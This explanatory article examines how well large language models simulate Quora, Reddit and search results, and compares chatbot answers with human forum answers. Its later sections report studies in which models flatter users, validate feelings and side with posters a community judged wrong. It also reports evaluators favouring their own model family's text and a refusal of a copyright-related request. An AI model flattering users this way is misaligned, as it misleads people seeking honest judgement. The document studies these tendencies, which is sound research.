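# Simulating search and forum results with large language models, and how closely they match the real ones

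## What does it mean to simulate search or forum results, and why do researchers do it?

Simulating search or forum results means asking a large language model to write what a search engine or discussion site would return for a given query. Researchers use the output in place of real platform data, for instance to learn what people ask about a subject or to test a moderation rule.

In *The Gig's Up*, for example, Lancaster (2024) opened a fresh session of ChatGPT and told it to act as Quora, a site where members of the public answer one another's questions, and to give the first ten results of a search for "gig economy", each with a question and a summary of the answer. ChatGPT supplied all ten. One summary began "The top answer argues that", although there was no top answer. The procedure did not retrieve anything from Quora, and ChatGPT wrote likely text from what it had learned in training.

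Text of this kind is a simulated result. The real page, post or thread it can be checked against is the ground truth, and fidelity is how closely the two match on a stated measure. A simulation can be much larger than a list of ten. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) had models write whole conversations in the style of the discussion site Reddit. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) filled a working copy of a technology forum with artificial users and let them post for 30 simulated days.

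### How the model produces the text

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Web text includes forum threads, so the model learns both what people on forums write about and how they write. At this stage it is a base model, which only continues text. Given the top of a forum page, it generates more of the page. The developer then usually trains it further to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind ChatGPT, which responds to instructions such as "act as Quora".

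The extra training makes it harder to simulate a convincing forum. Tomašević and colleagues considered standard models too polite and agreeable for a site where people really quarrel, so they chose an "uncensored" one, Dolphin Mistral 24B. Bouleimen and colleagues expected Meta's Llama 3, whose training text reportedly includes a lot of forum dialogue, to pass for Reddit more easily than GPT-4o, which OpenAI optimised as a commercial chatbot. Their readers did find Llama 3 harder to spot, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training text from that of the chatbot tuning.

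Chance enters when the model writes. At each step it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. This is sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and p_i is its probability. Suppose that only two words could follow "gig work is": "flexible", with a score of 2, and "exhausting", with a score of 1. The model writes "flexible" 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. At a temperature of 0 the software always takes the top token, so a hundred requests for a forum post return nearly the same post each time. Raising the temperature varies the wording, but every draw still comes from the same model.

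Finally, a model has a training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. One of the real Quora questions in Lancaster's comparison asked about profitable opportunities in 2024. A model with a 2023 cutoff can write a question that mentions 2024, but its training text contains no answers from people who were working that year.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

A simulated result imitates what a platform would return, while a direct answer is a chatbot's reply in its own voice. Someone who types "What is the gig economy?" into a chatbot gets a direct answer. Many more studies compare direct answers with human ones than test simulated platforms, and findings about direct answers may not apply to simulated results. Lancaster took the idea for the Quora test from work that compared ChatGPT's direct answers to medical questions with human replies.

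An answer written after retrieval is different again, because the model receives real documents before it writes. PPC Land (2025) describes this process in Microsoft's Grounding with Bing Search. A software agent decides whether a question needs a search, Bing returns relevant passages from the web, and the model uses them to write a reply with links to the sites. The reply can include events after the training cutoff and has real sources, though it can still misreport them. Many current chatbots search without being asked, so a researcher who wants a simulated result has to turn the search tool off, or may get an answer based on retrieval without knowing it.

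The remaining task is to simulate the people who search, using a results page that the model didn't write. In *USimAgent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4, at temperature 0, receives a search task, writes out its reasoning and decides whether to stop. If it goes on, it writes a query, looks at the titles and abstracts that come back, picks results to click, notes what it has read and starts another round. Zhang and colleagues compared its behaviour with 164 search sessions by 40 people. Its queries were closer to the human ones than those of older methods, scoring 0.46 against 0.28 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences. It was worse than the best older model at predicting clicks, perhaps because it didn't reproduce people's habit of favouring results near the top of the page. These results don't show whether a model could write the page itself.

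### Why researchers substitute simulated results for real ones

Researchers complain most often about access to data. They used to collect posts through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request data in bulk. Twitter, now X, once let academics fetch 10 million tweets a month for free, according to UNC Charlotte's *Academic Research Product Track*. The company has since ended affordable academic access, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) recounts, and Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used widely.

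X later charged flat rates, including $200 and $5,000 a month, then replaced them with a charge per item, as heise's *Usage-based instead of flat rate* explains. Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) dates the change to February 2026 and notes that only "public utility" apps still get free access. X charges $0.005 for each post read and caps the ordinary plan at 3 million posts a month. At that rate, the 10 million posts that were once free cost $50,000, and collecting them takes four months without an enterprise contract.

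In the EU, however, the Digital Services Act obliges X to give researchers access to data. The EU fined the company €120 million in late 2025 and accepted its proposed remedies on 15 July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X then had six months, until January 2027, to carry them out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). Meanwhile, the US government has said it will join the attempt to overturn the fine (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) list problems with official research channels, including gatekeeping, technical restrictions and gaps in the data. They also point out that nobody had systematically checked how closely the output matches what users see. Data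 from these channels may therefore be an imperfect ground truth.

Reddit has been less restrictive towards academics, at least on paper. When it moved to charge for its API in April 2023, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that researchers would keep free access, Fortune (2023) reported. Yet *Reddit blackout announcements*, a dataset on the protest that followed, carries a warning that the new prices put this sort of collection out of reach without outside funding. Huffman's argument a year later, when Reddit published its first Public Content Policy, was that commercial users should pay, according to Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024). The terms quoted in *PETLP* (2025) allow non-commercial academic work but forbid researchers to redistribute the data or any model trained on it, which makes it hard for others to repeat a study. Reddit also runs a research programme, still in beta, with "dozens"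 of participants by the count in OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*

Search engines have further restricted access to their results. Microsoft set 11 August 2025 as the end date for the Bing Search APIs, and its *SharePoint Pages* (2026) confirms that they are gone. Microsoft recommended Grounding with Bing Search as the replacement, but PPC Land points out that developers cannot see the raw results there, so they cannot use it to get a real results page for comparison. Google is giving users of its Custom Search JSON API until 1 January 2027 to move elsewhere, according to its *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*. It has already closed the API to new customers, as Schmalbach notes in *Google's Custom Search API Has an Expiration Date*. Anyone who needs to search the whole web has to apply to Google for a quote because it publishes no prices, according to heise's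 *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers*.

Price matters most to people who need many searches, such as those who train software agents to search. Schmalbach gives Google's rate as $5 per 1,000 queries, with a limit of 10,000 a day, so a million queries would cost about $5,000 and take 100 days. Microsoft's replacement costs $35 per 1,000, or $35,000 per million. Running a language model also costs money, but a researcher with suitable hardware can run one without a daily quota.

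Researchers also use simulations for ethical reasons. To find out whether a new feed or moderation rule reduces abuse, a platform would have to test it on people who may not know they are in an experiment, and Bouleimen and colleagues note that some interventions have made matters worse. Testing on simulated users avoids this risk to real people. Researchers can also rerun a simulation from the same starting point, which they can't do with a live community. Tomašević and colleagues ran their simulated forum 30 times from the same settings.

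These are good reasons to want a substitute, but they don't show that the substitute is accurate. Researchers have more reason to simulate a forum when they can't get its real posts, but without those posts they have nothing to compare the simulated ones with. Tomašević and colleagues avoided this problem by modelling Voat, a Reddit-like site for which a complete record exists.

### What would count as success

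Researchers mean at least three things when they call a simulation good. The strictest is that it contains the same questions, pages or claims as the real results. One measure of this is coverage, the share of the claims, topics or viewpoints in the real results that also appear in the simulated ones. The score depends on how closely two items must match to count as the same. In Lancaster's comparison, the real list from Quora included "What are the pros and cons of pursuing a career in the gig economy?", and ChatGPT's list included "What are the pros and cons of the gig economy?" Word-for-word matching would count this as a miss and looser matching would count it as a hit, although only the real question comes from somebody who might take the work.

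Under a looser standard, the individual posts may all be invented, provided that topics, opinions and styles occur in the same proportions as in the real results. Tomašević and colleagues take this view, arguing that a simulation succeeds by reproducing the right overall patterns for the right reasons, "not by matching individuals or text". The reasons matter if the aim is to predict what happens when a rule changes, because a model can produce the correct proportions today through a process that would no longer produce them under the new rule.

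Alternatively, researchers can ask only whether the simulated results serve their purpose as well as real ones would. This is the standard most easily met by accident, and findings based on it generalise least, because success for one purpose is weak evidence of success for another.

If a forum has 100 threads about a medicine, 60 complaining of side effects and 40 praising it, a model might simulate the forum by inventing 100 new threads with the same split. These might work well for testing a program that sorts complaints from praise. But a drug-safety officer searching them for the first report of a rare reaction would find either nothing or, worse, a report that no patient ever made.

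A simulated searcher can find the same documents as people while often clicking on different results. In 78% of runs, the simulated searcher in *UXSim* (Zerhoudi and Granitzer, 2025) saved the same documents that a human user had found relevant. But when it was shown the results pages that people had seen, its clicks matched theirs with an F1 score of only 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match. Such a simulator may be good enough for testing whether a search engine lets users finish a task, but it is a poor basis for predicting which link they will click.

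Detectability is how accurately a reader or a trained classifier can tell simulated text from real text. It is separate from all three standards. For example, every reader could mistake a simulated thread for a real one even though hardly anyone on the real forum holds the opinion it expresses.

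## What happened when ChatGPT was asked to act as Quora?

In a February 2024 comparison, Lancaster examined whether a researcher could use ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-4, instead of Quora to find out what people ask about the gig economy and what answers they get. Gig work is paid work that people take on job by job, often through an app. The comparison is an early test of a simulated forum, and it is small enough to check by hand.

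To collect the real set, Lancaster searched Google for "gig economy" in a private browser window, restricted the results to Quora and took the first ten pages readable without an account. He saved each question and had ChatGPT summarise the top answer. For the simulated set, ChatGPT acted as Quora and wrote ten questions and answer summaries. Lancaster describes his instruction but doesn't print its exact wording. ChatGPT then helped devise categories for the questions and compare the two sets.

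### The two lists of questions

Four of the ten real questions have a recognisable counterpart in the simulated list:

| Real question on Quora (shortened) | Closest simulated question (shortened) |
|---|---|
| What is the gig economy, and how can one take part? | What is it and how does it work? |
| How does it affect the way people earn money? | How has it changed employment? |
| Have you explored it for income? | None |
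| What are the pros and cons of a career in it? | What are its pros and cons? |
| What are some profitable opportunities in 2024? | None |
| What is the gig economy, and what is the digital economy? | None for the comparison |
| What impact has it had on recent events? | None |
| How can regulation protect workers' rights and job security? | How does it affect workers' rights? |
| What is the Labour Party's policy on these workers? | None |
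| How does it differ from a "hustle economy"? | None |

Coverage is 40% if a shared subject is enough for a match, and zero if the whole question has to be the same. Most of the questions ChatGPT missed depend on a particular time, country or person. One is about 2024, one is about recent events, one is about a British political party, and one asks readers whether they have tried gig work.

ChatGPT replaced them with six broader questions: whether the gig economy is sustainable, whether it can replace traditional employment, what role technology plays in it, what its biggest challenges are, how its platforms make money, and what its future is. These could be asked about almost any industry with a word or two changed. Lancaster mentions labour rights as a feature of the simulated versions, but ChatGPT did not add the topic, since both lists include a question about workers' rights.

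The lists also differ in who seems to be asking. Four of the real questions could come from someone considering gig work: how to take part, whether others have tried it for income, what a career in it is like, and what pays well this year. None of the simulated questions has this point of view, and the only one about making money concerns how the platforms make it.

ChatGPT's questions also differ from the real ones in style, a problem later researchers have tried to correct. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) used invented Quora questions in an experiment on which tasks models choose. The prompt for generating them described real questions as "messy, casual, sometimes blunt, sometimes oddly specific" and included eight genuine examples. It also banned anything resembling "What role does X play in Y", the form ChatGPT had used for its question about technology.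 One of the resulting questions starts, in lower case, "what's so special about fungi". However, most of the real questions in Lancaster's list are fairly tidy, so the two lists differ less in style than in subject.

### How different are the two mixes of topics?

The analysis used eight categories, and a question could belong to more than one. The ten real questions received 17 tags and the ten simulated ones received 18.

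| Category | Real tags | Simulated tags | Real share minus simulated share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and structure | 3 (17.6%) | 1 (5.6%) | +12.1 |
| Economic impact | 4 (23.5%) | 2 (11.1%) | +12.4 |
| Workforce dynamics | 3 (17.6%) | 4 (22.2%) | −4.6 |
| Pros and cons | 1 (5.9%) | 1 (5.6%) | +0.3 |
| Legislation and regulation | 2 (11.8%) | 3 (16.7%) | −4.9 |
| Technological impact | 1 (5.9%) | 3 (16.7%) | −10.8 |
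| Sustainability and future outlook | 1 (5.9%) | 3 (16.7%) | −10.8 |
| Comparative analysis | 2 (11.8%) | 1 (5.6%) | +6.2 |

Lancaster charts the categories without reducing them to a single figure. A suitable one is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

Here p_i is the share of the real tags in category i, and q_i is the share of the simulated tags. The distance is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. The absolute differences in the table add up to about 62 percentage points. This total counts each mismatch twice, once in the category missing a tag and once in the category with an extra one, so the formula halves it to get 0.31. This means that 31% of the simulated tags would have to move to other categories to match the real mix.

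With only ten questions on each side, chance can easily produce a distance of 0.31. If someone shuffled all 20 questions, along with their tags, and dealt them into two lists of ten, the lists would be about 0.33 apart on average. The measured distance is therefore no evidence that Quora and ChatGPT favour different topics.

The distance is also no evidence that ChatGPT and Quora favour the same topics. An even split of tags across the eight categories, which requires no knowledge of Quora, is only 0.21 from the real mix. The tags are also debatable. For example, the question about profitable opportunities in 2024 is tagged as future outlook. Moving one tag can change the distance by up to 0.06.

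The categories also hide the clearest difference between the lists, because none is reserved for questions from people who want to earn money. Both "What are some profitable opportunities in the gig economy in 2024?" and "How do gig economy platforms make money?" count as economic impact, though a person looking for work would ask the first and a business student might ask the second.

### Do the results support the conclusion?

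Lancaster concluded that people come to Quora with questions about making money, and that the answers often contain personal experiences and examples. He found ChatGPT's versions less personal and more conceptual, with more discussion of employment and labour rights. He therefore recommended ChatGPT for a quick overview, and Quora for detail, recent developments and personal experience.

The lists somewhat support the claim about money. If the 20 questions had been split between the two lists at random, all four from would-be workers would have landed in the real list only about 4% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence if Lancaster had decided beforehand to count such questions, but anyone who looks for a difference between two short lists will probably find one.

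The claim about policy is easier to see in the answers than in the categories, where legislation is tagged three times for the simulated answers and twice for the real ones. Seven of the ten simulated answers mention job security, benefits, workers' rights or regulation to protect workers, compared with two of the ten summaries of real answers. The summaries of real answers are also more concrete. They name Uber, Airbnb and Upwork, and one mentions robotaxis and drones, while the simulated answers don't name any companies.

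The claim about personal experience has much less support, because none of the ten real summaries describes one. The summary for "Have you explored the gig economy or sharing economy for income opportunities?" begins with "Yes" but then describes gig work in general, not what the person who answered had done. The summary on the pros and cons of a gig career lists only pros. The original answers may have contained both stories and drawbacks, and Lancaster may have seen them, but he doesn't reproduce the answers, so readers can't check.

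Google chose and ranked the real pages, whereas ChatGPT had to imitate Quora's own search, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two search engines. Lancaster tried one query and reports one simulated list, so we can't tell how much the list would change in another session, or whether a technical or medical subject would give the same result. He acknowledges that the study is small. In a footnote he calls it primarily a demonstration of how ChatGPT can assist research, not a finished paper, and remarks that a motivated researcher could produce similar papers daily.

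### One model in three roles

ChatGPT wrote the simulated answers, summarised the real ones and helped to compare them. Using one model for all three tasks can make the two sets of answers look more alike than they are and misrepresent how they differ.

The summaries show signs of this. "Flexible" or "flexibility" appears in eight of the ten real summaries, compared with five of the simulated answers, counting "flexibly". Two neighbouring real summaries give irregular income as an example of the "challenges". These repetitions may come from how people talk about gig work or from how ChatGPT writes about it.

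Later experiments make the second explanation plausible. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, some of them from Reddit. All three models cut first-person pronouns, whether they were asked to improve the story or just to rewrite it. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes in style about a third smaller but didn't reverse them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models cut pronouns by 40–60% when they edited people's drafts, and the text became more impersonal.

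These models were rewriting and editing, not summarising. A summary has to leave things out, so it would probably lose at least as much of the narrator. It can also misrepresent the speaker. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) gives the example of a model that summarised part of a life-story interview as showing "hatred for white people". If ChatGPT's summaries removed personal detail from the Quora answers, Lancaster's method understated the difference he was trying to describe.

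Some of the real answers may have been machine-written before ChatGPT summarised them. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a trained detector on 245,131 Quora answers from January 2022 to October 2024. The share it flagged as AI-generated peaked at 38.95% in August 2023 and was mostly between 22% and 31% in 2024. The detector wrongly flagged only 1.36% of human answers from Quora, so false positives explain little of that share. If Lancaster's ten answers were typical of those posted in early 2024, two or three would have come from a model. Some were probably older, which would lower the number.

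Comparing the sets raises a different problem if the same model, or a closely related method, both produces a result and evaluates it. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call this circularity in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They studied search systems whose results had been reordered by Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to judge relevance. When Umbrela also did the scoring, twelve systems got more than 0.95 out of 1, while human judges gave them between 0.68 and 0.72. The reordering improved the results by human standards, but Umbrela's scores could not show by how much.

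Researchers disagree about whether models favour their own writing because it is their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which model judges preferred text from their own family of models, or from models that behave similarly. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, showed that much of this apparent favouritism comes from uncertainty about hard questions. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a rival's, and replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. The judge was often about as likely to vote for the replacement as for its own answer. Across 16 models and nine datasets, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect.

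Self-preference is probably a minor problem in the Quora test, because ChatGPT did not have to choose a winner. Its role in creating the categories matters more. Technology, legislation and future outlook account for half of the simulated tags but less than a quarter of the real ones. These categories suit ChatGPT's own questions, and someone who had read only the Quora list might have chosen "finding work" and "what it pays" instead.

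### A better version of the test

A larger version would need many queries from different fields, chosen in advance. Chance differences shrink with the square root of the number of questions. With 50 queries and ten results for each, two sets with the same underlying mix would be roughly 0.05 apart instead of 0.33, if the questions are independent and the number of categories is similar. The categories would have to work for any subject. Wang and colleagues sorted Quora questions by what the asker wants, such as an explanation, a recommendation or relationship advice. A similar scheme would separate people looking for work from people studying the economy.

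The real results should come from Quora's own search, with the date and full text of every answer. Having a model condense the answers would bring back the earlier problem and could also hide disagreement. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), every model tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions when it summarised 1,000 opinions. The simulated results should also be full answers, collected over several sessions per query with web search turned off, and the prompt, model version and temperature should be recorded. A second prompt could include a few real questions as examples, to find out how much of the difference between real and simulated results comes from giving the model an instruction without examples.

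Real answers that are certain to be human are harder to get. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. Answers from before December 2022 are much safer, since Sun and colleagues' detector flagged very few of them, but a model may have seen them in training and could repeat them. Answers written after the model's training cutoff avoid that problem but need screening for AI-generated text. Testing old and new answers separately would make sense.

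Two people who don't know which texts are simulated should tag each question, so that their agreement can be measured. A model could help with a large set if it came from a different family and people checked a sample of its work. *QuaLLM* (2024) shows why that check is necessary. Two researchers listed concerns from forum posts by hand and compared a model's lists with their own. The model scored 0.78 for completeness but only 0.55 for factuality, mainly because it included concerns that were in the posts but off the subject.

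Finally, the test needs to compare real results with each other, to show how much they normally differ. *Towards Realistic Synthetic User-Generated Content* (2024), which simulates Reddit threads, compares one set of real threads with another. A researcher using Quora could do the same with two random halves of the real questions.

Nobody appears to have repeated the Quora test. The closest later study, *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026), compared invented and real questions about a university faculty in Warsaw. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 that they had recently needed answered. Two people familiar with the faculty derived categories from the students' questions and fixed them before checking how the invented ones fitted, so that the model didn't shape the categories. However, only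 one person annotated each question.

The students' questions concentrated on a few practical needs. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of their questions and 8.3% of the model's, and the academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of theirs and none of the model's. Internships came up more than four times as often in the model's questions as in the students'. The students' questions, such as "Session end date?", averaged 6.8 words, while the model's averaged 15.7.

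Kucia and Gawlik found a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.203 between the two mixes. Like total variation distance, this measure runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for no overlap, but values of the two measures are not directly comparable. To see how much of the gap could be due to sample size, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of 165 questions from the model's own output and compared each with the whole. The average divergence was 0.016, so chance explains little of the gap.

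This result fits Lancaster's impression that people ask about what they need to do, while a model covers the subject more evenly. It is not a replication, because Gemini wrote its questions from documents and was not told to imitate students. The students were also filling in a survey, which may have made their questions shorter than those they would type into a real service.

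## How do a chatbot's own answers differ from the answers people post?

The Quora and Warsaw comparisons were mainly about questions. There is much more evidence on answers, because many researchers have put real forum questions to a chatbot and compared its direct answers with the replies people posted. These comparisons show what a researcher gets by replacing forum answers with a chatbot's, though they don't test simulated results.

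### Two early comparisons and what followed

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They used the free version, which then ran GPT-3.5, and started a new session for each question. They spent about 216 hours labelling the replies sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted human answer, documentation and tutorials.

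The study found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and unnecessary material in 77%. The most common error was misunderstanding the question. For example, one person asked how to use public and private access modifiers, which control what other code can reach, and ChatGPT instead explained the benefits of encapsulation, the general principle behind them. ChatGPT's answer differed in substance from the accepted one in 78% of cases, though a different answer can also be right.

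Twelve programmers then compared pairs of answers without knowing which was ChatGPT's. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time. They could run the code and look things up, but they failed to recognise a wrong answer 39% of the time.

For medical questions, by contrast, clinicians preferred the chatbot's answers. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit community where moderators check the credentials of the doctors who reply. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT, again with GPT-3.5, and three clinicians judged each pair of answers. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 judgements and rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

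The clinicians did not know who had written which answer, but all were co-authors of the paper. ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long as the doctors'. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the doctors' answers, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 62%, so length probably explains some of the preference but not all.

The two studies also compared ChatGPT with different kinds of human answer, which may partly explain why the programmers and the clinicians disagreed. The Stack Overflow answers were accepted ones, chosen by the person who asked the question, while the r/AskDocs answers were whatever a volunteer doctor had written, often in a few sentences.

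OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3.5, so the 52% error rate is weak evidence about current chatbots. The preference for chatbots' medical answers has held up better. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, showed 65 of the original r/AskDocs pairs to 1,454 members of the public, who also found the chatbot's answers more empathetic, regardless of who they believed had written them. In 2026, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Reddit replies from users tagged as physicians. The human replies received more negative ratings in nine of ten areas. Outside forums, however, physicians gave better medication advice than ChatGPT in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025).

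### How similar are the answers in meaning?

Knowing which answers people prefer doesn't tell us how similar the answers are. Alsulami (2026) tried to measure similarity directly in *A topic-aware evaluation of ChatGPT's semantic alignment with community answers*, using 500 questions from Yahoo! Answers, a general question-and-answer site that closed in 2021. The study compared the answers that users had chosen as best with new ones from GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model by 2026.

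The comparison uses BERTScore, which can match words that differ in spelling but are close in meaning. A language model, BERT, turns every token in both answers into a list of numbers, or vector, that depends on the words around it. The software then finds the closest match for each token in the other answer and averages the similarities:

P = (1/m) Σ_i max_j cos(a_i, h_j)

R = (1/n) Σ_j max_i cos(a_i, h_j)

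F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here a_i is the vector for one of the m tokens in the chatbot's answer, h_j is the vector for one of the n tokens in the human answer, and cos is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If a human answer has four tokens whose best matches are 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65, then the recall, R, is their average, 0.80. Recall falls when the chatbot leaves out something the person wrote. F1 combines recall with precision, P, which falls when the chatbot adds something the person didn't write.

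The average F1 was 0.824, which Alsulami interprets as strong agreement. However, that is halfway between the lowest score, 0.750, and the highest, 0.898, and a score near the lowest can mean that two answers have nothing in common. One of the five lowest-scoring questions asked for an essay on the American colonies. The human answer was missing from the data and ChatGPT wrote a detailed outline, yet the pair still scored at least 0.750. The study doesn't report a baseline for unrelated text, which it could have obtained by scoring each chatbot answer against the human answer to a different question.

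Software sorted the questions into 15 topics. Human and ChatGPT answers were most similar for definitions, science and technical troubleshooting, and least similar for emotional advice, opinions and vague requests for help with homework. When somebody asked who hit the longest home run at Jacobs Field, a baseball park in Cleveland, the human and ChatGPT both gave Jim Thome's name, the date and the distance of 511 feet. There are many more ways to answer someone who asks what to do about a relationship.

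Alsulami also cites the Stack Overflow study as finding that developers preferred ChatGPT's answers in 68% of cases. The published figure is 35%.

### A better answer can be a worse simulation

Another of the five lowest scores went to a question from a Yahoo! user who typed a long string of o's and la's and asked how to sing. The community chose "mmmm lalalalalalalalalaLA" as the best answer. ChatGPT recommended breathing techniques, vocal warm-ups and perhaps a vocal coach. Its answer is more useful to anyone who wants to sing, but it would mislead a researcher studying what people post on Yahoo! Answers.

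Most studies that compare chatbots with forums evaluate which answers are better. A researcher who needs a substitute for forum data has to know whether the chatbot's answers resemble the ones people post, including those that are wrong, rude, incomplete or about the people posting them. In the r/AskDocs study, the clinicians rated 27.2% of the doctors' answers as less than acceptable in quality, but only 2.6% of ChatGPT's. Someone who used ChatGPT's answers to estimate how often people get poor medical advice on Reddit would therefore underestimate the rate by about 90%.

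A model's mistakes may differ from people's, so making mistakes doesn't necessarily make it a more faithful imitation. Kabir and colleagues saw ChatGPT write a loop that would run only while a number was both below 0 and above 10. They considered this an obvious mistake that human programmers rarely make. Five of their twelve programmers said that unexpected or impossible errors helped them recognise ChatGPT's answers.

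These studies compared chatbots' answers with accepted answers, best answers, or replies from verified doctors, and left out most other posts. Ruben and colleagues also excluded replies in which the doctor asked for more information, since these implied a continuing conversation. That makes sense for comparing finished answers, but real threads contain such replies, along with jokes and bad guesses that nobody voted for. The gap between a chatbot's answers and a whole forum is therefore probably wider than these studies measured.

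### Content

Lancaster's impression that forum answers are more personal has some support on Stack Overflow, though only from word counts. Kabir and colleagues counted types of words in 2,000 further pairs of answers. ChatGPT used 26% fewer words about perception, such as seeing and hearing, and scored 38.5% lower on a measure of spontaneous, unguarded language. Neither result is a count of actual stories. But five of the twelve programmers said they had recognised human answers by tricks and insights that come only from experience. Human answers also warned more often about the side effects of a fix. ChatGPT often offered several solutions where the accepted answer gave one.

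A chatbot can answer a question without addressing its most important detail. In one r/AskDocs exchange, a 28-year-old whose cardiologist was checking for a narrowed aorta was frightened after reading that people who weren't treated as infants live to 35 on average. A doctor replied that the figure described people who never get treatment, and that the patient had probably not developed the complications that cause early death. ChatGPT defined the condition, said that the outlook depends on many factors, and recommended a cardiologist and perhaps a mental health professional, but didn't mention the figure.

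That example may not be typical. In a study by Ruben and colleagues, trained assistants rated the answers on a three-point scale without knowing their source. For personal attention and active listening, the chatbot averaged 2.41 and the doctors 1.56. A chatbot can score well on this by repeating the patient's symptoms and worries, even if it says nothing specific about them.

Chatbots also leave out things that people post freely. When Yahoo! users asked for song lyrics and links to Bulgarian rap, other users supplied the full lyrics and a long list of downloads. ChatGPT refused both requests on copyright grounds, so someone using it to study how people share pirated music would not get the answers they needed.

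Chatbots and people differ less in their use of sources. *OMNI* found GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about level with the Reddit doctors in only this one of ten areas, and its raters often marked references as not applicable. The age of the question also matters. GPT-3.5 made errors on 58% of the Stack Overflow questions posted after ChatGPT's release, compared with 47% of the older ones.

### Framing

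Chatbots' answers differ most clearly from people's in how far they take the asker's side. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared answers from eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with human answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels agreed with those of three human annotators in more than 83% of a checked sample.

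| Feature of the answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the asker's feelings | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways to cope or think differently | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the asker's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

One person wrote that their partner had started vaping and that everything he said felt like a lie. The human answer began "End it." GPT-4o's answer expressed sympathy and suggested open communication and professional help.

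Willingness to blame is easier to measure on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) explains that commenters can blame the poster, clear the poster, blame everyone, blame nobody or ask for more information. Most comparisons use only the first two verdicts, so they leave out much of the disagreement a simulation would need to reproduce.

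For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In an example from the earlier study, someone had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

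Some models are more lenient than others. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict, GPT-4o excused 52% of the people the community had blamed and blamed 5% of those it had cleared. Gemini 1.5 Flash excused only 18% of those the community had blamed, but blamed 47% of those it had cleared. Asking for direct advice "even if critical" led models to wrongly excuse fewer people but wrongly blame more. GPT-4o then wrongly excused 41% and wrongly blamed 10%, while one Llama model's rate of wrongful blame rose from 38% to 77%. A researcher can therefore make a chatbot harsher by adding a sentence to the prompt, but some of the extra blame may fall on people Reddit would have cleared.

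Whether a chatbot blames someone can also depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as gender. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,270 posts from the same community, changing only the genders. GPT-5 mini cleared a man who wouldn't move closer to his boyfriend's university because of the cost, but blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Across four models, making the other person a woman multiplied the odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2, although all the gender changes together altered only 5–19% of verdicts.

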